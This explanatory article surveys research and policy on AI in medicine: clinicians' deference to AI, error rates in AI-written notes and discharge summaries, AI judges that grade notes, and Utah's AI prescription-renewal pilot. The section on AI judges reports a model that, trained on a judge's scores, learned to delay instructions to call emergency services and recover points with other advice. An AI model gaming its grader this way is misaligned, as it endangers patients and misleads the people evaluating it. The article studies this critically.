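Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A doctor may not think of a rare hormone disorder, but once the software suggests it, a blood test can confirm or exclude it. AI can save time here even if many of its suggestions are wrong, as long as the tests are safe and cheap.

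### Making review work better

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's appears to help. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The CORA experiment also suggests this, because the only physicians who ended up right when CORA was wrong had started with the right answer.

Clinicians should also keep their own opinion out of the prompt, at least at first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published cases. When the prompt included a clinician's misleading view, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. A doctor who shares a wrong hunch may therefore get it back as what looks like an independent second opinion. Stating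 in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's output may still become overconfident when the AI agrees with them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then read them again with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Some of these changes may have come from reading the mammograms twice, because no group did a second reading without AI.

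It also takes time, since the doctor does the original work and then reads the AI's answer. A hospital could reserve it for decisions that clinicians can judge for themselves and where an error would do serious harm.

Clinicians can also be given cues about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

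The trial tested both cues together, so its results don't separate their effects. The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. Other models will often disagree with a planted error, which replaces the model's own answer. A model's own mistakes are harder to catch this way because different models often fail on the same question, as the study of medical image questions found.

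General reminders look weaker. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the disclaimer in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* on medical students and found it ineffective. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asking physicians to judge whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis did not make them more accurate, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. Unlike the traffic light, these measures gave the reader no new information about the answer in question.

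A hospital that relies on review could measure its own detection rate by planting errors in a training copy of the software, away from real patients. It would also need to include correct outputs, to count false alarms, and keep errors rare enough that staff do not expect one every time. If staff caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 37% and 63%. Even 37% would be more than twice the 15.8% in the *npj Digital Medicine* study, though the comparison would be fair only if the errors were equally hard to spot.

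## Clinical notes and discharge summaries written by AI

A doctor who signs a real AI-written note can check it only against their memory of the patient or the material it was based on. They don't have a list of errors to find, as a hospital does when it plants errors in training software.

### From speech to note, and from record to summary

An AI scribe records the consultation through a microphone in the room. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record. *For the record*, a 2026 review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription and note-writing are different tasks. A transcript should match what people said, whereas writing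 a note takes judgement about what matters and what to leave out.

To produce a discharge summary, software collects the notes, test results and medicine lists from a hospital stay, and a language model condenses them into a page or two for whoever looks after the patient next. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the notes supplied to the model averaged 5,598 words per patient, which would take a doctor about 23 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

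A doctor who has just seen a patient can notice if the note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned. But the doctor who signs a discharge summary may have met the patient only that morning. Suppose a colleague stopped a blood thinner on the third day because of bleeding, but the summary lists it as a current medicine. The signing doctor may not know about the bleeding, and the family doctor, who may have no access to the hospital's notes, could then renew the prescription. Anyone who later reads an AI scribe's note also has difficulty spotting errors, especially if the hospital has deleted the recording.

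If a scribe wrote some of the notes in the record, a summary can repeat their errors. Checking the summary against the whole record would not reveal those errors, because the two would match.

### How often the text is wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes on mock consultations with family doctors. The team, which works for an AI scribe company, tested 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. Most of the set-ups were different instructions to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted hallucinations, which were statements the transcript did not support, and omissions, which were clinically relevant statements missing from the note. An error was *major*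 if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The framework grades major errors by the harm they could do, on a five-level scale from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients.

| Error | Number | Rate per sentence | Average per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 19 |
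| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 380 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 64 |

The two published rates, for all hallucinations and all omissions, look low because they are per sentence. The omission rate looks especially low because the average transcript had 110 sentences, and few conversations contain that many worth recording. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

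The instructions made a large difference. One set-up, in which the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The best set-up produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. This is encouraging, but finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The team had also refined its instructions on the same consultations, so they might work less well on new ones.

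Commercial scribes have since become common. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error. The panel confirmed at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%). It confirmed 618 findings in total, but these represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches could find the same one. The largest group of errors involved medicines and allergies.

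| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
|---|---|
| The doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| The patient said she took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| The doctor and patient spoke by telephone | Findings from a physical examination |
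| The doctor found swollen, red knees | No swelling or redness |
| The doctor said an ECG (a heart tracing) still needed arranging | An ECG performed that day |

The invented aspirin allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note included a thumb splint that the doctor had proposed but immediately replaced with a wrist brace.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. However, the panel probably rejected some real errors, which would make the measured error rate too low. An independent clinician judged all 12 confirmed findings in a sample to be genuine, but also accepted four that the panel had rejected. Either the panel was too strict or the clinician tended to accept whatever looked like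 an error, and the sample is too small to tell which.

Summaries of longer records have similar problems. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination, 47% left out relevant information and 33% had no errors. Most errors were unlikely to do much harm, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. The 42% is a share of summaries, whereas the 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues is a share of sentences and works out at 42 hallucinations per 100 notes. The two percentages therefore don't show that one system was far worse than the other.

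Doctors' notes contain errors too. Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. In a scribe supplier's study cited by Fox and colleagues, 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations contained hallucinations. AI notes may therefore be only somewhat worse than doctors' notes, or no worse, but these studies can't settle the question because they count errors differently.

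*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, also found scribes recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses. The NHS was using 27 of these products, and none was regulated as a medical device.

### What doctors catch before they sign

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, reported in October 2026, that compared AI drafts with the versions doctors signed in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that doctors assembled from standard templates or to documents that a language model drafted and doctors edited. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

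Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor is likely to notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces something the doctor expects to see. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

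The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so most of them evidently did more than click to approve. But an editing rate is poor evidence that doctors checked the drafts thoroughly, since a doctor can improve a summary's wording and leave a wrong diagnosis in it.

Yesil reasonably concludes that human oversight is imperfect, but the outcome was better than that suggests. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the AI-assisted documents as well as the others. Only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as 5%. The doctors had also just treated these children, so they may have caught more errors than a doctor summarising a three-week stay would.

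Time spent checking AI drafts also reduces the time doctors save. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 doctors at a Japanese eye department wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who wrote their own, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and their referral letters took longer. Stanford University (2026) reports that doctors who used its discharge-summary tool felt much less burnt out, although it saved them less time than they thought. Relief from a tedious task is a benefit, but it may also make doctors less willing to reread the record. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors in a study of 384 discharges used AI text in 57% of their final notes, and missing details were the main concern.

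### The Pieces settlement

A hospital that doubts its doctors will catch every error may look for software that rarely makes them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for the staff looking after them. The company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

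The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and reached a settlement in September 2024. In a press release, the state alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about its products (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Healthcare Dive reports that the attorney general called the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy.

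Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces paid no money under the settlement, which did not establish the true rate.

The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their intended use, their known limitations and the kinds of misuse that could harm patients.

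Without these disclosures, "less than one in 100,000" means little. Pieces said it had generated 5.4 million summaries, so a per-summary rate would mean fewer than 54 severe hallucinations, while a per-sentence rate would mean fewer than 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences. A hospital would also need to know what makes a hallucination severe and whether omissions count. A product could regularly leave out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns and still have a perfect hallucination rate, because leaving out an instruction is not a hallucination.

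The method of detection matters most when severe hallucinations are this rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains one, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. A trained clinician needed 92 minutes to label one summary in the study by Mendel and the University of Massachusetts, and at that pace the check would take 460,000 hours. The company could instead count the errors that users report, but if users notice only one in six, the true rate is six times the reported rate.

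If a company also uses AI to search for errors, the error rate it finds depends on the instructions it gives the AI. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

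### AI models that grade notes

Suppliers already use AI to grade AI-written text because clinicians can't read enough of it. One supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. The grading model, or *AI judge*, typically reads the transcript and the note, then scores the note against written criteria.

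LLM judges are much better at detecting false statements than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges were right for 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the pairs with a missing fact. Asking judges to check for completeness did not solve this. When given that instruction and asked for a yes-or-no answer, they flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete notes.

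Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, this method would flag 37 of them, along with 56 complete notes. Among the notes that passed, 7% would still lack a fact, compared with 10% of all the notes. Such a judge can help direct a clinician's attention, but a pass from it is weak evidence that a note is complete. These poor results are more credible because the team that reported them runs AI judges commercially.

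A judge can also look accurate when it misses every dangerous note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, published in November 2026, illustrates this with notes that omit the chest-pain instruction. If five of 100 notes omit it, a judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five others agrees with clinicians on 90 notes but has a sensitivity of zero. If 50 notes omitted it, a judge with five misses and five false alarms would still agree on 90 notes, but its sensitivity would be 90%.

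The article's main argument is that validating a judge does not show that changes based on its scores are safe. For example, a company might compare two prompts for its scribe. The first produces long notes, 5 in 100 of which omit the chest-pain instruction. The second produces shorter notes, but 20 in 100 omit it. The judge's criteria reward brevity and do not mention follow-up advice, so it scores the second prompt's notes higher. Its scores might match those of clinicians who apply the same criteria, so it would pass validation. The company's quality scores would then rise after it released a scribe that omits the instruction four times as often.

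To catch this, the company would need clinicians to compare the two versions on consultations that were not used to choose between them. The clinicians should not know which version wrote each note or how the judge scored it. They should also look for harms that the judge's criteria leave out. The article recommends more demanding tests for changes that could do more harm or be hard to reverse, so a minor change would not need a full clinical trial.

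Some evidence suggests that the danger is real. The article describes a model that researchers trained on a judge's scores for medical consultations. The model learned to delay the crucial instruction, such as calling emergency services, and regain the lost points by adding other advice. After training, its answers were less appropriate according to separate criteria written by doctors. The study did not measure harm to patients, and nobody has tested whether the article's proposed safeguards work at a reasonable cost.

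Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 did not use human experts for validation, and the others typically used three.

### Checks worth keeping

Since doctors cannot compare every sentence with its source, they should concentrate on the details most likely to cause harm if wrong. They should check medicines and doses first, partly because ordinary software can help. A program can compare the medicines in a discharge summary with the hospital's prescribing record and list every difference, without using a language model. This would reveal, for example, a blood thinner that was stopped on the third day but still appears in the summary. The doctor then only has to decide which differences are intentional.

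Allergies should be checked against the existing record or with the patient. A scribe should also record an unknown answer as unknown. Asgari and colleagues got better notes after telling the model to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked information and to always document whether the patient had drug allergies.

Negations are easy to skim past, and they made up 30% of the hallucinations in that study. "No chest pain" and "chest pain" differ by one word but can lead to opposite decisions. The doctor who saw the patient is the best person to check negations and any examination findings, since later readers will assume the examination took place. Software could make wrongly expanded abbreviations easier to catch by showing the original beside each expansion.

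Doctors need to check deliberately for missing follow-up instructions, because nothing on the page will show that one has been left out. They can check each note for when the patient should come back and which symptoms should prompt an earlier return. A patient who receives a copy before leaving may also notice that something is missing.

Linking each sentence in a note to the relevant part of the recording or record makes it much quicker to check what the note contains. For example, a reader could click on an entry about an aspirin allergy and find that the answer was inaudible. But if the note omits an instruction, there is no sentence to link. To find out how often its notes omit important facts, a hospital has to take a random sample of consultations, identify the important facts in each recording or record, and check whether the note includes them. The sample should include notes that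 an AI judge has passed, and the hospital has to draw the sample before deleting the recordings.

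## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI system may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor seeing them, whereas a doctor signs an AI-written note before it becomes part of the record. Doctronic, a New York company, has been testing the system on Utah residents since January 2026. It covers about 190 medicines, including metoprolol, atorvastatin and bupropion, but no controlled drugs or injections. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a medicine or change a dose.

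Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a renewal, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that are testing AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, says the state will not treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The state also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue.

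### From the patient to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure has no refills left on her metoprolol. According to Doctronic, she can start a renewal by scanning a code at the pharmacy counter. She confirms that she is in Utah, chooses the medicine and a pharmacy, uploads her identity card and a selfie, and pays $4 (Healthesystems, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot*, 2026).

She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches her identity. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a database that a Doctronic founder said connects to about 95% of pharmacies. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the system must pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

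The AI also asks her why she takes metoprolol, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It asks about allergies, recent illness, blood tests and everything else she takes, and checks for harmful interactions. If the case is complicated, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, the system must escalate it to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

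These steps give good evidence of her identity and past prescriptions, but weaker evidence of her current health. Metoprolol slows the heart. If her pulse has fallen too low and she feels only a little tired, she may not mention the tiredness, and a list of past prescriptions would not show the low pulse.

### What the pharmacist can check

The renewal reaches the pharmacy through the usual electronic prescribing system. The agreement requires Doctronic to identify it clearly as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist can also compare the dose with earlier prescriptions, check the pharmacy's own records for interactions and allergies, and question the patient. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, which the AI cannot do.

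The agreement does not require the label to show the patient's answers or whether a physician reviewed them. The pharmacist therefore has to trust that the AI asked the right questions, the patient understood them, and the system escalated the case if it should have. A family doctor's renewal usually arrives without reasons too, but the doctor has probably examined the patient and can open the patient's record.

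Pharmacists have their own legal duty, called *corresponding responsibility*, to judge whether a prescription is proper. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asked how this duty applies when AI makes the decision. The agreement does not resolve this. Its waivers protect Doctronic and the clinicians it uses, but do not cover action against a pharmacist who dispenses a bad renewal.

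A script that Doctronic wrote for pharmacy staff could make them less cautious. If a patient asks whether the service is legitimate, staff are to answer that it is "a state-approved program". Utah did approve the pilot, but under the agreement this is not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI. Staff are also to tell patients that the pharmacy can dispense only when a prescription has refills left, but a Utah rule lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine that the patient is taking and the pharmacy has on file. An emergency refill might be all our metoprolol patient needs until she can see her doctor.

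### The stages of review

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the company's AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases. Doctronic's founders were among the researchers. The study did little to validate the system for renewals, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still suitable. That evidence has to come from the pilot. The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases.

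| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter |

Some press accounts differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes, which would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them. The agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole programme, as does Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% sampling begins in phase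 two, but the agreement starts it in phase three. The office can amend the plan in writing, but its April description of the phases still had sampling start in phase three.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. The researchers who tested IDx-DR, by contrast, chose their thresholds for sensitivity and specificity before the trial. Without thresholds, Utah officials will have to decide after seeing a result whether it is good enough.

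Even a perfect result in phase one would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a share p of renewals contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n reviews is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 250 reviews reveal no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. After 1,250 reviews without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000.

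The limit is higher for any one group of medicines. If ten of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and the AI makes no serious errors with them, its true rate of serious errors for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

The rule of three also holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share d of these errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For example, physicians who catch half of the errors and find none in 250 reviews can rule out only rates above 2.4%. Utah's reviewers may miss errors because they see the AI's recommendation, and doctors in the experiments with planted errors often went along with a wrong one.

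### Results so far

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the percentages, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Outcome | Share | Out of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
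| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The first physician to review a case withheld approval only when they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Only these cases got a second review, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often a single physician would approve the AI's recommendation.

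Both figures depend on what the AI gathered, because the physicians judged each case from that information. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, the reviewer might have no reason to suspect that the patient had fainted. Doctronic also uses a language model to check every conversation, but the tests on clinical notes showed that language models used this way are poor at noticing what is missing.

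The state welcomed the unnecessary escalations as appropriate caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. In every 1,000 cases, the AI escalated 87 unnecessarily and 193 correctly. A looser setting could reduce the unnecessary escalations, but it could also approve some cases that should be escalated. Physicians would need to review the new setting because the earlier results came from a more cautious system.

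Later figures come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. This figure and the earlier 72% probably count different things, because a request can fail before the AI makes any clinical decision, for example if the medicine is not on the list.

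Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI in each case. If the AI completed all 13 requests, they make up more than 2% of those it completed. A safety concern is not necessarily a serious error, and in phase one a physician can stop the renewal. But 13 cases are too many to assume that the system makes almost no mistakes.

The same figures suggest that sampling in phase three would reveal little at the current volume. The AI completed fewer than 70 requests a month on average, so a sample of 5–10% would be about three to seven renewals. Even at seven a month, physicians would need three years to review another 250.

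Utah's own review of the results, which uses ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor, was still under way in the autumn. This improves on relying only on the company's physicians, but volunteers who read the same AI-gathered information would miss the same problems. Calling a sample of patients and obtaining their laboratory results would be a stronger test.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic itself analyzed cases where physicians disagreed with the AI and, using a published scale, rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users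 unlikely. The lack of incident reports is only weak reassurance, because a patient who slowly gets worse on an outdated dose may never connect the decline with the renewal. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension on April 20. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

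The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that it could cancel the pilot if safety fell short. It invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the state and the board have since formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and physician oversight.

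The state's reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it is a much weaker answer to the board's concern about phase three, when most patients would get a renewal without a physician's reassessment. The board's standard is also higher than ordinary practice, since busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. A fair test would compare the AI with those clinics, but the pilot has no comparison group of that kind.

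### What the AI cannot see

Critics also object that the system does not need access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed, but a doctor's record may also contain blood results, heart rate, new diagnoses, and a note that a specialist stopped the medicine last month. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues observed that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic.

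In a memo dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered making access to records compulsory. It instead recommended that, on the first or second visit, Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record why.

The office had two main reasons. First, roughly 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude people the service could help most. Second, other clinicians already renew medicines with incomplete information, as pharmacists do with emergency refills. The office acknowledged that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and because past records matter most in long-term illness.

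The office also argues, less convincingly, that compulsory records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, whose dose depends on thyroid tests, and metformin, for which the memo itself says a kidney function test is relevant.

The memo also proposes extra checks that rely on laboratory results. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would need current results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also wants to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the original list had already dealt with the problem.

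### The FDA and malpractice insurance

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but this does not mean the agency has tested the system and found it safe. The exemption for decision support would fit phase three poorly, because it applies only if a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. In that phase, most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician's review, and the pharmacist might see only the prescription and the AI label.

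Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy covering its AI (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether such a company is responsible for mistakes in the same way a prescribing doctor is.

Insurance also helps patients only if they can bring a claim. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

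### What prescribers would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that issues prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with such problems. For high-risk refills and all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less and opposition exceeded 83%.

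Of the clinicians, 86% already used AI at work, so they were not hostile to it in general. But they answered through email lists and were not a random sample. Even with a random sample, the 23.5% figure would be compatible with true support of between about 17% and 31%.

Most respondents would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. This works only if the system's confidence is *calibrated*, so that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Utah's agreement requires escalation for complicated or conflicting cases but does not require Doctronic to test calibration.

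The clinicians also wanted different help depending on why the AI was unsure. If several treatments were reasonable, they preferred to see the options side by side. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, more of them wanted no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues support withholding the recommendation to guard against automation bias.

Respondents placed more responsibility for a bad outcome on organisations, such as the AI company and the health system, than on individual clinicians. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had shown them its uncertainty and they had agreed with its decision. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that a system with these safeguards would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous prescriber. Utah's phase one resembles closely supervised decision support, but phase three would not.

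### New pilots

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and it brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The companies now involved are Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

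The acne pilot goes further than renewals because the AI can issue a patient's first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for some time. An acne system has to distinguish acne from similar-looking conditions and choose a treatment the patient may never have used. Doctronic's agreement rates are not evidence that an AI can do this, so the evaluators will have to test the diagnoses as well as the prescriptions.

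## Dividing the duties between supplier, hospital and clinician

Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue, but it does not settle whether the company, the physician named on the prescription or the pharmacist would be at fault for a harmful renewal. Hospitals that use AI face similar uncertainty. England has tried to reduce this uncertainty by requiring suppliers and hospitals to produce separate safety evidence before a system goes live. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has focused on who should be held responsible for harm.

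### England's paired safety cases

Two National Health Service (NHS) standards cover health software in England, including AI. DCB0129 applies to the supplier, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the product. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each organisation must work out how the software could harm patients, reduce those risks and justify whatever risk remains, but neither standard sets a minimum accuracy.

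Each organisation records its safety work in a *hazard log*, which lists each potential source of harm with its causes, possible effects and controls. The log also gives each risk a rating that combines severity and likelihood. The *safety case* is the argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Each organisation must also appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, to oversee the process. This officer is responsible for the quality of the safety work, while other clinicians decide how to treat individual patients.

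Suppose a supplier sells software that drafts discharge summaries. Its hazard log includes the risk that the model gives an early note more weight than a later one and lists a blood thinner that a doctor has stopped. This could cause serious bleeding, so the supplier rates the severity as major. As a control, it adds an ordinary program that compares each summary with the hospital's prescribing record and highlights any difference. In tests, the model makes this mistake in 12 summaries and the program highlights all 12. The supplier lowers its likelihood estimate, although that result is compatible with a program that misses up to 22% of such mistakes.

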